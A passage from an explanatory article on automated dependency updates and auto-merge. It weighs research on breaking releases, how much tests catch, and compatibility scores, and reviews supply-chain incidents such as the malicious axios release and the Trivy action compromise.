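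Sometimes the publisher knows that a minor release is breaking. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ArcadeDB, a database that upgraded Gremlin, a query language for graph databases, from 3.7.4 to 3.8.0. The new version raises an overflow error when a query adds one to the largest number that fits in a standard 64-bit integer. One of ArcadeDB's tests expected the result that the old version returned. Gremlin's upgrade guide lists the new arithmetic as a breaking change, but a bot that reads only the version number would classify the update as minor.

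A change can also break software that uses the package in an unusual way. Version 4.3.0 of terser, a tool that compresses JavaScript, began to put an extra pair of parentheses around some functions. The compressed programs still did the same thing, but a test in the package assetgraph-builder failed because it compared terser's output with an exact pattern of text. A publisher can't anticipate every such use, so even a careful one will sometimes mislabel a release.

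Changelogs are only a partial safeguard because they omit many breaking changes. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Mostafa and colleagues, who found documentation for 27.7% of the behavioural incompatibilities they detected. Venturini and colleagues report a higher figure, 78.1%, but it includes bug reports and fixes written after the breakage. Changelogs mentioned only 23 of their 64 cases when the change was introduced.

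Chen, Bi and colleagues reviewed 97 studies in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) and found that tools detect interface changes accurately but cover behavioural changes poorly. Client projects' own tests often miss behavioural changes too, according to *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025).

### Breakages in use

Copilot code review, GitHub's automated code review service, failed in June 2026 after it automatically took the latest release of a dependency. ilert, a company that sells incident-management software, summarizes GitHub's report in its *Postmortem Library*. Review jobs that had already started kept running until they timed out, and the last cleared at 19:59 UTC. GitHub pinned the dependency to a version known to work and promised compatibility checks for future versions. It also shortened the time limits and added monitoring for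 reviews that fail to complete. The new monitoring suggests that GitHub's existing alerts had covered this kind of failure poorly.

Pinning would have changed little if new versions already had to be merged, so the repair suggests that GitHub's service was installing them without a merge. If so, the unpinned install caused the failure, and a lockfile with auto-merge might have prevented it, provided that a required check started the review service.

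A failure at Spotify the same year looks more like a case of auto-merge. According to Luo and colleagues, the company reported in September 2026 that an automated dependency upgrade had passed its safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users. A person may still have approved the merge, but the case shows that a faulty update can pass a large engineering organisation's checks.

Bug trackers and release histories contain more detail about faults in packages. Venturini and colleagues reconstructed several cases in which npm installed a breaking release because it fell within the version range a project accepted, so there was no pull request to review.

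Version 1.4.0 of socket.io, which handles live connections between browsers and servers, changed a list of connections into an object indexed by connection. It was numbered as a minor release, but it broke many programs that used it, including karma, which runs tests in web browsers. Karma's maintainers changed their code and published karma 0.13.19 within a day. In that time, npm served karma about 146,000 times. Many of those downloads were probably repeat fetches by build machines, so the number of people affected is unknown.

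A slower failure began in November 2015, when version 1.0.4 of ember-cli-qunit, a testing add-on for the Ember web framework, changed the type of object that one of its functions returned. Nothing broke until August 2018, when another package, broccoli-plugin, released version 1.3.1 to fix a bug. The fix included a stricter check on the objects the package received, which rejected the type ember-cli-qunit had been returning for almost three years. Installing a third package that relied on both then failed. Version 1.4.3 of ember-cli-qunit fixed the problem by changing the type again. The problem lasted fifteen days, during which npm served broccoli-plugin about 384,000 times.

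No test of the 2015 release could have caught this fault, because the code it conflicted with didn't exist yet. The 2018 patch was a reasonable bug fix on its own. A team that updated broccoli-plugin by itself, with a required check that installed everything from scratch, would have seen the failure at once. A team that took both packages in one lockfile refresh would also have seen it, but would then have had to work out which new version was responsible.

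Most accidental breakages probably leave little evidence. If an auto-merged update breaks a page and a developer reverts it ten minutes later, the repository gains one commit with a message such as "Revert bump of parse-dates", and the team has little reason to publish anything more. Companies write public post-mortems mainly for outages that customers noticed, and they may blame the dependency without mentioning who or what approved the update.

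### Going back a version

Some of these quiet repairs are *downgrades*, where a project returns to an older version of a package. Tanaka and colleagues cite work by Côgo and colleagues (2021) showing that developers respond to problematic releases by downgrading. Mirhosseini and Parnin counted 22,063 downgrades and 136,459 upgrades in projects that used Greenkeeper, or about one downgrade for every six upgrades. The downgrade typically came two or three days after the upgrade.

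Mirhosseini and Parnin infer from the short gap that developers updated quickly and then found their code no longer worked. This is plausible for many of the downgrades. But the count also includes changes that only narrowed the range of versions a project would accept, so one in six is not an estimate of how many updates broke something.

They also warn that the bot's pull requests can increase the need for rollbacks, because projects using the bot made 35% more downgrades than projects with no update tool. But the projects using the bot also upgraded about 1.6 times as often, so on these averages, a given update doesn't seem to have been more likely to need undoing.

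Counting downgrades also misses many repairs, because developers often fix a break by moving to a newer version. In Venturini and colleagues' sample, packages at the end of the dependency chain repaired a break by changing or removing the faulty dependency in 28 cases. They moved to a newer version in 20 of these and to an older one in only 6. Packages in the middle of the chain, which had users of their own to protect, moved to an older version in 10 cases out of 20.

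Half of the 64 breaks ended when the publisher of the faulty package released a fix, after a median of seven days. Client packages that had to recover by themselves took a median of 134 days. Even after a break, client packages and those in the middle of the dependency chain kept the same kind of version range in about 60% of cases, so most continued to accept new releases automatically.

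## Can passing tests stand in for a reviewer?

When nobody reads an update, the project's tests are almost the only check on whether it merges, and passing them is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. In a study of 521 Java projects, half of the test suites ran less than 58% of the functions their projects called in direct dependencies. When the researchers planted faults in dependency code that the tests did run, the tests caught slightly under half of those faults on average. Tests stop many bad updates, especially those that crash the program, but they offer almost no protection against a deliberately malicious release.

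### What a test has to do

A test catches a bad update only if it runs the part of the dependency that changed and then checks something that the change affects. In the invented web shop, `parse-dates` 2.3.2 began to swap the day and month in dates such as `03/04/2026`. A test of the shop's search page never runs that code. A test that orders a delivery for `25/12/2026` runs it but passes, because that date can only be read one way. A test that enters `03/04/2026` also passes if it checks only that the confirmation page loads. To catch the fault, a test has to enter an ambiguous date and compare the delivery day with the right one.

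*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* describes a real change of this kind in commons-text, a Java text library. One of its functions splits text into a list. Programs could add items to that list until version 1.10 fixed its size, which made adding an item raise an error. A test that splits "apple,banana" and checks for the two fruits passes both before and after the change. The error appears only when another part of the program tries to add a third fruit.

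Some tests never run the dependency. *BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) points out that developers often replace it with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. If the shop's tests mock `parse-dates`, they give the same result whichever version the bot installs.

In Java, the compiler catches some bad updates before any test runs. *BUMP* (2024) collects 571 Java updates that broke a project's build. Only 188 of them failed at the testing stage, and the rest failed at other points, such as compilation. JavaScript and Python projects often have no compilation step, so their tests also have to catch calls to functions that no longer exist. Adding a compiler would help only partly, because compilers generally don't detect changes in behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which such changes made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that npm maintainers had marked.

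### How much tests reach

In *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2022) sampled Java repositories that displayed a badge from a CI or code-quality service, which they took as a sign that the project had tests. Their measuring tools worked on 521 of these repositories.

For each project, the researchers listed the dependency functions that its code calls and recorded which of them ran during the tests. The median project's tests ran 58% of the functions it called directly, but in 67 of the 521 projects the tests ran less than 10%. For transitive dependencies, the researchers mapped the chains of calls that could lead from the project's code into packages further down, and the median was 21%. That figure is probably too low, because the map includes chains that never occur in practice. But the sample favours projects with tests, so an ordinary repository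 may well do worse on both measures.

The low figure for transitive dependencies matters because more than half of the breaks in Venturini and colleagues' npm study came from such dependencies. A lockfile refresh can update many of these packages at once, so it changes the code that tests reach least.

A recent study suggests that direct coverage hasn't improved much. In *FIKA*, Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) found that existing tests in eight Java projects ran an average of 54% of the places where a project calls a dependency. The figure ranged from 70% in GraphHopper, which plans routes on maps, to 18% in PDFBox, which handles PDF files.

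PDFBox's tests cover 60% of its code overall, but a team that looked only at this total would badly overestimate how well the tests exercise its dependencies. Most of the gap between overall and dependency coverage comes from logging, because the calls that record errors run only when something goes wrong. GOV.UK expects tests to cover more than 95% of an application's code, which leaves much less room for such a gap but does not rule it out. Mocks can also inflate a coverage figure, because a line that calls a mock still counts as having run.

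### How much they catch

Hejderup and Gousios planted small errors in the dependencies of 262 projects to find out whether tests detect faults in the code they run. For example, they replaced a plus with a minus, or a "greater than" with a "not equal to". They changed only functions that the tests already ran. This produced 1,122,420 artificial updates, and they ran each project's tests against them.

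On average, a project's tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. But in a quarter of the projects, tests caught at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies, so a team with thorough tests has good reason to trust them more than the averages suggest.

Small logical errors are hard to notice, and many real breaking changes are cruder. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing* introduced extremely crude faults by emptying whole functions in two Java libraries so that they returned nothing useful. The tests of 27 projects that used the libraries caught 141 of the 158 faults, or 89%. One project's test still passed when the spreadsheet it produced was missing rows and columns, because it checked only that the conversion finished without an error.

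Hejderup and Gousios also built Uppdatera, a tool that uses *static analysis*, which examines code without running it. Uppdatera compares the old and new source of a dependency, finds the functions whose logic has changed, and reports the update as potentially unsafe if the project's code can reach any of them. It flagged 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% of those in transitive ones. Many of the faults it missed involved programs that load or generate code while running, which makes their calls hard to trace in advance.

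That comparison favors Uppdatera because every planted change was a fault in a function that the project used, so a tool that warns about any reachable change could not raise a false alarm. Real updates also contain harmless changes. The researchers examined 22 real updates, all proposed by Dependabot in April 2020. After reading the code, they judged 15 to be safe and 4 unsafe. The other 3 were for packages that the project listed but never used.

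| | Tests | Uppdatera |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe updates caught | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Safe updates wrongly flagged | 1 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Two of the three unsafe updates that passed the tests were minor releases, which many auto-merge rules would have let through. The sample is tiny, though, and maintainers confirmed the researchers' judgement in only one of the four unsafe cases. In that case, a new version of the library commons-lang3 changed how it calculates the similarity between two texts, which broke the logic of a media server.

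A team that used Uppdatera to block merges would have sent almost half of the safe updates to a person, losing much of the time that auto-merge saves. Uppdatera looks more useful for choosing which updates to examine closely, since it also identifies the changed functions that the project can reach.

### Adding tests automatically

Language models can write some of the missing tests. Gamage and colleagues used one to write short programs that reach untested calls to dependencies, and succeeded for 609 of 1,465 calls. By design, these programs don't check what a call returns, so they would reveal an update that makes the call crash but not one that makes it return a wrong value.

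Raj and colleagues asked models to write complete tests, including checks. They used 89 updates from *BUMP* that had made the projects' own tests fail, and hid those tests from the models. The best of the three models wrote tests that caught 27 of the 89 breaks. Across all the models and settings, 3,566 generated tests detected a break, about 95% because a class or function was missing. Only 25 compared a value with the expected one.

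The best performer was GPT-4o, now an old model, and each model had only one attempt at each test. Most of the test files didn't compile. A current coding agent can read the error message and try again, so it would almost certainly get more of them to compile. Deciding what result a test should expect is a harder problem.

A tool can catch some of what tests miss by recording the values that pass between a project and its dependency during the tests, then comparing the recordings before and after an update. A prototype in *Client–Library Compatibility Testing* caught 151 of the 158 emptied functions this way, ten more than the projects' tests did. But the recordings also change when the publisher fixes a bug, so someone still has to judge whether a difference matters.

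### Evidence from other people's tests

A project with weak tests could rely on the dependency's own tests instead, but these often miss functions that other projects use. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) examined ten libraries and, for each, 50 projects that depended on it. On average, only 32% of a library's dependent projects had all the functions they used fully covered by the library's tests.

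Dependabot's compatibility score instead pools test results from projects that have tried the same update. When `parse-dates` 2.3.2 comes out, for example, Dependabot opens similar pull requests in many projects. According to *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan, 2024), the score counts only those where CI runs and the tests were passing beforehand. If the tests still pass in 48 of 50 such pull requests, the score is 96%. A pull request counts whether or not anyone merges it, so projects can delay merging and still share results.

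Each score applies to one exact pair of versions, so the update from 2.3.0 to 2.3.2 has a separate score from the update from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2. If a pair has fewer than five results, the badge shows "unknown".

Developers rarely see a score. In He and colleagues' data, only 3.4% of pull requests had a known score, and these covered only 0.5% of version pairs. Popular packages didn't seem to have much better coverage. For 20 npm packages with more than a million weekly downloads each, 98.5% of the possible version pairs had no score, although many of those pairs were jumps that few projects would make.

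Rombaut and colleagues found that 83% of 618,045 score records had fewer than five results. They suggest pooling results from all starting versions that share a major number, which would have raised the share with at least five results from 17% to 68%. But a shortage of results doesn't explain every missing score. Another study, by He and colleagues, found version pairs with plenty of CI results and no score, including an update to axios, a package for making web requests. When they asked Dependabot's maintainers about the missing scores, the maintainers said the information was confidential.

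In Rombaut and colleagues' records, 76% of the scores with enough results were above 90%, so the badge does little to separate risky updates from safe ones. The badge also doesn't show how many results the score is based on. A release that passes in five out of five projects scores 100%, while one that passes in 99 out of 100 scores 99%, though the second record is much stronger evidence. If an update broke one project in five, five randomly chosen projects would still all pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For half of the scores, Rombaut and colleagues found that the 90% confidence interval extended more than 15 percentage points from the score shown.

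The results behind a score also vary in quality. About 11% of the checks that Rombaut and colleagues classified had no bearing on compatibility, such as one that adds a label to the pull request, though 94% of the counted pull requests had at least one build or test check. The larger problem is that a project counts as a success even when its tests miss a break. Pooling results helps when different projects test different functions, but a hundred passing projects give little evidence about how `parse-dates` reads an ambiguous date if hardly any of them test it.

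Checks can also fail when an update is fine. Developers merged 28% of the Dependabot pull requests whose CI had failed. Rombaut and colleagues attribute this to failures that the developers knew were unrelated to the update. An auto-merge rule would have held all of these back, so a team with unreliable tests still has to merge some good updates by hand.

Renovate's *Merge Confidence* describes an equivalent feature, which shows four badges on a pull request: the age of the release, the share of the package's Renovate users who have adopted it, the share of updates that passed tests, and an overall confidence level. "Low" means that Mend expects a breaking change, and "Neutral" means that it has too little data or can't decide. "High" means a very low chance of a breaking change, and "Very High" applies only to releases that are months old and have either wide adoption or very good test results.

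Mend's percentages give extra weight to organisations, private repositories and projects with reliable tests. This addresses one weakness of Dependabot's score, which counts every project equally. But Mend hasn't published its algorithm and doesn't plan to, so outsiders can see a rating but can't recompute it or check how the weighting works.

Mend also has a commercial interest in the ratings. Mend's *Merge Confidence Workflows* describes a feature of its paid products that lets customers, and some open-source projects, act on the ratings. For instance, a team can automatically merge only the updates rated "Very High". Because those releases are months old, such a rule also imposes a long wait, and any benefit could come from the wait as much as from the test results.

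### A worked estimate

The calculation below is an illustration for an invented JavaScript project. It estimates how many breaking updates would pass the project's tests and merge in a year:

```
missed breaks = updates per year
                × chance that an update breaks the project
                × (1 − share of calls tested × share of faults caught)
```

The median project in He and colleagues' data received 204 Dependabot pull requests in at most 20 months. At a merge rate of about 70%, that comes to at least 80 or so merged updates a year, and the example rounds this up to 100. For the chance of a break, it uses 5%, the rate that Ochoa and colleagues estimated for patch releases in Java. Hejderup and Gousios supply the other two numbers, with tests running a mean of 55% of direct calls and catching 47% of the faults in the code they run. Together, these tests catch about 26% of all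 faults and miss 74%:

100 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.55 × 0.47) ≈ 3.7

So about five updates a year would break something, and the tests would catch one of them. The result depends on coverage and on how obvious the faults are. The last column uses the 89% catch rate for emptied functions:

| Share of dependency calls that tests run | Missed breaks a year, small logical faults | Missed breaks a year, drastic faults |
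|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 55% | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 0.6 |

Raising test coverage from 55% to 100% removes about three-quarters of the missed breaks if updates mostly fail by crashing, but little more than a quarter if they mostly fail by returning slightly wrong answers. In the second case, the team would gain more from tests that check results closely.

The chance of a break is the least certain input. *Breaking-Good* (2024) cites a study by Jayasuriya and colleagues in which 11.58% of dependency updates contained changes that broke the project using them. At that rate, the number of missed breaks in the example rises from 3.7 to 8.6.

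Another study by Jayasuriya and colleagues, cited in *Client–Library Compatibility Testing*, found that upgrading dependencies to their latest versions made tests fail in 2.3% of cases. That figure counts only the breaks that tests caught. If tests catch 26% of breaks, nearly 9% of upgrades would break something, and tests would miss the break in more than 6% of upgrades.

These numbers give a rough scale rather than a forecast, because they apply Java results to a JavaScript project and multiply averages from different sets of projects. The 5% rate covers only interface changes, which tend to crash a program when it reaches them, so the drastic column may suit it better. Changes in behaviour would add subtler breaks. A missed break may also do no harm for months if it affects a feature that customers rarely use. Still, on these inputs, a busy project with average tests should expect a few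 faulty updates a year to merge with every check passing.

### Why tests say little about malice

The estimate doesn't apply to malicious releases. Tests sometimes catch an honest mistake because the publisher didn't choose where to make it. An attacker, however, has good reason to keep the package working, because a failed build would draw attention to the release.

Suppose that `parse-dates` 2.3.3 returns the right date every time but also sends the shop's passwords to a stranger. Every date test would pass, even if the tests ran every line of the package, because developers don't normally check that a date function makes no network connections. Hejderup and Gousios mention a real case, the npm package event-stream, in which a malicious maintainer hid code for stealing bitcoin wallets. Developers whose projects depended on the package didn't notice.

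More sensitive methods have the same weakness. The recording prototype in *Client–Library Compatibility Testing* missed seven of the 158 planted faults. Some of the missed faults changed what the library did in the background, such as writing output, without changing the values it returned, and code that steals passwords can do the same.

Uppdatera could flag malicious code in a function that the shop calls, but it would give the same warning for a harmless change. It could miss malicious code in an installation script, because npm can run such a script when it installs a package, without the shop's code calling anything.

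Pooled test results could make a malicious release look safer. If the release passes the tests in every project that tries it, Dependabot gives it a compatibility score of 100%, and each new project whose tests pass adds to the evidence in its favour.

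## Which malicious releases were merged automatically?

On 31 March 2026, bots merged a malicious version of axios, a popular JavaScript package for making web requests, into the main branches of at least 50 public repositories. This is the best-documented case of auto-merge spreading an attack. Auto-merge could plausibly have spread most other well-known compromises too, but the number of automatic merges is unknown. In an attack on the security scanner Trivy, twelve days before the axios attack, some projects' CI ran the malicious code before the update was merged, while it was still an open pull request.

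### The axios release

The attacker got in by deceiving the lead maintainer of axios. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, quotes the maintainer's account of how the attacker used a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting to gain access to the maintainer's computer. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the scheme to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

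The attacker used the maintainer's npm account to publish axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and axios 0.30.4 at 01:00, according to Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). Version 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0 and only added a dependency called `plain-crypto-js`, which axios never used. The malicious version of that package had appeared on npm 22 minutes before axios 1.14.1, and its install script downloaded a program for controlling the machine remotely.

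Most auto-merge rules would have accepted this release. It was numbered as a patch, and axios still worked, so a project's tests would pass. A rule like the approved list that GOV.UK abandoned could have held the update back, because it would have added `plain-crypto-js` to the lockfile.

npm's public records contained another warning sign. The project's build system had published 1.14.0 through trusted publishing, and npm's entry for that version lists GitHub Actions as the publisher. The entry for 1.14.1 listed the maintainer's personal account, with a new email address. The usual merge workflow checks who opened the pull request, but it doesn't check who published the package.

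The timeline below combines times from Datadog and GitGuardian with one from VentureBeat, which cites Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' computers for attacks.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 as the latest version |
| About 00:23 | Huntress detects the first infection, 89 seconds after the release |
| About 00:25 | Dependabot makes the first public commit that adopts the release |
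| About 01:00 | Dependabot proposes the update to JHipster |
| About 01:16 | JHipster's repository merges it automatically |
| 01:38 | Another axios maintainer proposes a way to mark the malicious versions as deprecated |
| 02:19 | A researcher reports the compromise on GitHub, and the attacker later deletes the report |
| 03:00 | The same researcher files a third report, which stays up |
| 03:25 | npm replaces `plain-crypto-js` with a harmless placeholder |
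| About 03:40 | npm removes both axios versions |

The malicious release was therefore usable for about three hours. For much of that time, a developer who checked the project's GitHub page might have found no warning, because the attacker also controlled the lead maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete the first two reports.

The first infection came before the first Dependabot commit. Unpinned installs would have fetched axios 1.14.1 as soon as it appeared. Huntress confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers, but that figure doesn't separate machines that installed the release directly from machines that received it through a merged update.

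GitGuardian's most detailed case is JHipster, which generates starter code for web applications. A workflow in its public repository, `generator-jhipster`, sets GitHub to merge any Dependabot update that isn't a major release once the required checks pass. Dependabot proposed axios 1.14.1 about 40 minutes after its release. GitHub merged it 56 minutes after the release, more than 20 minutes before the other axios maintainer first responded publicly. According to GitGuardian, a simple code search on GitHub finds thousands of workflows that auto-merge Dependabot's updates.

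A rule that allows automatic merges only during working hours, like the University of Cambridge's, would have kept this release from merging in Britain, where it was available from 01:21 to about 04:40 local time. A malicious release at ten in the morning could still have merged under that rule.

Reverting also works much less well against malicious code than against a bug. Going back to axios 1.14.0 would not have removed whatever the install script in `plain-crypto-js` had already downloaded. The script deleted itself and replaced the package's manifest with a clean copy, so a developer who inspected the installed package afterwards would have seen no install script.

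### Counting the merges

GitGuardian found at least 895 public repositories that moved to a malicious version of axios while it was available. By the time of the analysis, 527 of them could still be examined. The last column gives each count as a share of those 527:

| Stage | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public repositories that took a malicious version | 895 | |
| Still available for study | 527 | 100% |
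| Changed by a direct push to a branch | 313 | 59.4% |
| Changed through a pull request | 214 | 40.6% |
| Pull request opened by a bot | 154 | 29.2% |
| Bot's pull request merged into the main branch | 95 | 18.0% |
| Bot's pull request merged by a bot | 50 | 9.5% |

Dependabot opened 111 of the 154 bot pull requests and Renovate opened 30. Bots merged 50 of the 154, equivalent to about a tenth of the repositories GitGuardian could study. Auto-merge therefore helped spread the malicious version, but most of these repositories received it in other ways.

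Non-bot accounts merged another 45 of the bots' pull requests. If people controlled those accounts, people merged nearly as many of these updates as the bots did.

Bots performed 53% of the merges in this group, compared with about 12% of merged Dependabot updates in the older data from He and colleagues. The difference may overstate any growth in auto-merge, because this group could include only updates merged within about three hours, while the median merged update in He and colleagues' data took about four hours. A short-lived malicious release mostly reaches the projects that merge fastest, so projects with auto-merge will be overrepresented among its victims.

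The 313 direct pushes are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. Some probably came from developers who had updated packages on their own computers. Others may have come from bots, since Renovate can push an update to the main branch without opening a pull request. GitGuardian's count doesn't break them down by author, so the number of unread bot updates that reached a main branch could be well above 50.

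The count could also be too high, because some projects have a bot that merges a pull request when a person tells it to, and GitHub might record the bot as the account that merged. GitGuardian says all 50 merges happened without any user interaction, but it gives supporting detail only for JHipster.

### How far the axios numbers go

The 895 repositories are a small and unusual part of the software that uses axios. Datadog reports over 3 million weekly downloads of the package and Techzine reports over 300 million, which are too far apart for either to be a useful denominator. Datadog also counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on axios. GitGuardian's figures don't include private company code, which may well be where a malicious update could do the most damage.

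Another 368 public repositories had become unavailable before the analysis. Their owners may have deleted them or made them private, perhaps because of the attack. The 9.5% share is too low if repositories with auto-merge were more likely than others to become unavailable, and too high if they were less likely.

GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked passwords and access tokens, so it has an interest in making automated updates look dangerous. Its counts are specific enough to be useful, but they don't fully support its description of updates being merged and pushed "without a single human approval", because they include 45 merges that it doesn't attribute to bots.

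It also calls JHipster's main branch "production code". A merge into the main branch doesn't prove that anyone deployed the change. JHipster's users normally install published releases of the generator, so this merge wouldn't have reached them unless the project had also made a release in time. GitGuardian's counts don't show how many of the 50 repositories deploy after every merge.

Errors in the attacker's code further limited the harm. On Linux, which most CI jobs use, the program sent the attacker a list of the files in several folders, then crashed if it was running in CI or a container. On Windows, it set itself to restart at each login but never began taking commands. Datadog reports no such error in the macOS version. The most exposed victims were therefore probably developers who installed axios on a Mac, including any who downloaded their team's main branch after a bot merged the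 update.

The result in CI was mild because of the crash on Linux, which the merge rules did not cause, so it is weak evidence for auto-merge. A more careful attacker would have gained more from the same 50 merges.

### Trivy and the pins that moved

Aqua Security's Trivy scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in CI through `trivy-action`, a ready-made step for GitHub Actions. On 19 March 2026, attackers with credentials left over from an earlier breach pointed most of the action's version labels to malicious code. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports that they changed 76 of the 77 labels and that the action was unsafe for about twelve hours. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) counts 75 of 76 labels and notes that more than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to the action.

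A project that referred to `trivy-action` by one of those labels could get the changed code without merging anything, because GitHub fetches whatever the label points to when CI runs. Pinning to a digest is supposed to prevent this by fixing the exact content. According to GitHub's advisory, projects pinned to a safe, recent commit were not affected.

However, in what GitGuardian calls a few particularly nasty cases, Renovate changed the pin itself. To see why, it helps to know how these pins look. Tanna (2026), in *A deep dive into the wild world of GitHub Actions' tagging formats*, explains that a project usually writes the version label in a comment beside the digest, both for human readers and for update bots. In this invented example, with shortened digests, the web shop has pinned `trivy-action`, and a bot proposes an update during the attack:

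```
before:  uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@4b7d91...  # 0.34.2
after:   uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@c02e58...  # 0.34.2
```

The bot looks up the label 0.34.2, finds that it now points to a different commit, and proposes the new digest. The bot is designed to keep the pin up to date with the label, but the attacker controls the label. If the bot is allowed to change the pin, the pin delays the malicious code only until the bot's next check.

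Automatically merging a digest replacement is riskier than it seems, because the version number stays the same, so a rule based on version numbers can't catch the swap.

An unchanged version number could instead be a reason to stop the update. Tanna points out that short labels such as `v6` are meant to move to each new release, so a new digest for one is routine. A full version number such as 0.34.2 should normally keep the same digest. GitGuardian recommends that Renovate's users stop the bot from changing a pin unless the version also changes, and says this would have prevented some of the Trivy compromises. This rule wouldn't have stopped axios 1.14.1, because that release had a new version number.

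Since October 2025, GitHub has also offered *immutable releases*, whose labels can't be moved after publication. Trivy's maintainers turned the feature on for `trivy-action` about two weeks before the attack. The attackers moved the label of every release except 0.35.0, the only one published after the maintainers made that change. But an "Immutable" badge doesn't prove that a release is safe. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that GitHub also showed the badge beside the poisoned labels, possibly because the attackers had locked them after moving them.

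Aqua Security therefore tells users to pin to the full hash and calls this the only reliable protection. This is good advice, provided that no bot replaces the hash without some further check and that the pinned code does not fetch other code by a movable label. Versions of `trivy-action` from before 9 April 2025 called another Trivy action, `setup-trivy`, by such a label. Projects pinned to one of those versions had a safe copy of `trivy-action` but would have received a malicious copy of `setup-trivy` if they ran it within a window of about four hours.

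### Malicious code in CI before a merge

One project that Renovate exposed in this way was k8gb, an open-source tool for distributing traffic between groups of servers. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the bot opened a pull request that moved the project's `trivy-action` digest to the malicious commit. Without waiting for a merge, the project's workflow ran the new version, which contacted the attackers' server.

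Sharma writes for StepSecurity, which sells the monitoring tool that detected the connection. Anyone can view the tool's records for public projects and check the claim. The connection shows that the malicious code ran in k8gb's CI, but not what, if anything, the code took.

CI is especially exposed to this kind of update because the pull request changes the CI instructions, and GitHub tests the new instructions by running them. In the Trivy attack, the code that was supposed to check the project also stole from it.

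The check could still pass. Aqua Security found that the malicious script ran first and the real Trivy scan followed, so users saw the output they expected. An auto-merge rule that waited for the scan to succeed might have merged the new digest into the main branch, where every later CI run would use it.

How much the malware could steal before a merge depended on the job's credentials. According to GitGuardian, a job triggered by an ordinary pull request gets no stored secrets and can only read the repository, but that is enough to steal a private project's source code. If the workflow uses the `pull_request_target` trigger instead, the malware can reach all the secrets in the CI configuration.

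The first part of that description understates the risk for many Renovate users. GitHub applies the restriction to pull requests from forks and from Dependabot, but Renovate usually works on a branch in the project's own repository, where a job can normally use any secrets the workflow gives it.

Counting merges also understates how many projects ran malicious code from ordinary packages. Bots opened 154 pull requests for the malicious axios versions, and 59 of them did not merge. Where CI installed the packages to test the update, the install script in `plain-crypto-js` would normally have run even without a merge.

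Auto-merge is still worse than an open pull request, because it spreads the code from one test machine to developers' computers and possibly to customers. But turning off auto-merge only addresses that spread. If the bot and CI stay as they are, the code will still reach the test machine.

### A malicious release that merged without harm

The Trivy attackers also published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. A bot run by Homebrew, which distributes software for macOS and Linux, opened a pull request for that version at 18:05 UTC. The update merged at 19:36, about an hour and a half before Trivy's maintainers began removing malicious labels from public view. Proulx describes both the pull request and the merge as automatic.

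Homebrew's users nevertheless received clean software. Homebrew compiles Trivy from its published source, which the attackers had not changed. They added the malicious code only during Trivy's own build process. Proulx at first reported that Homebrew had distributed infected copies, then corrected the article after another researcher pointed out the error.

This was lucky, since Homebrew's merge process hadn't detected anything wrong. If the attackers had put their code in the source, the same process would presumably have compiled and distributed it. Homebrew's maintainers later reverted to version 0.69.3 as a precaution.

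By contrast, a pull request from Trivy's own automation was not merged automatically. Aqua Security's bot opened it at 18:30 to use version 0.69.4 in the project's installation package for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It was still open when the maintainers discovered the attack, and they closed it at 21:50.

### Earlier incidents

A year before the Trivy attack, a similar one hit `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a pull request has changed. Semgrep's *Popular GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files is compromised* (2025) found on 14 March that every version label pointed to malicious code that printed projects' secrets in their CI logs. StepSecurity reproduced the attack and observed the action trying to read secrets from the CI machine's memory.

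As in the Trivy case, auto-merge is a plausible route here, because a bot could have replaced a safe digest with the malicious one and a rule could have merged the change. But projects that used the labels received the malicious code without any merge, and they probably account for most of the exposure.

In July 2025, an attacker tricked a maintainer of `eslint-config-prettier`, a package of settings that stop two popular development tools from conflicting, into giving up access to npm. The attacker then published malicious versions, numbered as patches, with an install script that attacked Windows computers. Many auto-merge rules accept patches to development tools, so it is very plausible that some projects merged these versions automatically. The Windows code would have done nothing on a Linux CI machine, so the tests would have passed. The danger would have begun when a developer on Windows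 installed the merged version.

In September 2025, an attacker deceived the maintainer of chalk and debug in a similar way and published patch releases of both packages and several others. Chalk and debug are small packages that colour text and print diagnostic messages, and a huge number of JavaScript projects depend on them indirectly. The attacker's code ran in web browsers, where it redirected cryptocurrency payments.

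Installing such a release did no harm until its code reached a website's visitors, so merging and deploying it mattered more than with axios. Auto-merge could plausibly have let the code through, particularly in lockfile refreshes. The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, so a site that deployed after every automatic merge would have been at greater risk than one that released weekly.

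In January 2022, the maintainer of colors and faker sabotaged both packages by publishing a version of colors that printed nonsense in an endless loop and a version of faker with its contents removed. Checks on who is publishing a package don't prevent this kind of sabotage, because the maintainer is authorized to publish.

However, most auto-merge rules would have left the new version of faker to a person, because it was a major release. Those rules would have accepted the first sabotaged version of colors, which was a patch, but its endless loop would probably have hung any tests that used colors. Auto-merge is plausible for colors in projects with weak tests, but unpinned installs more likely explain most of the disruption.

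### Attacks since the summer of 2026

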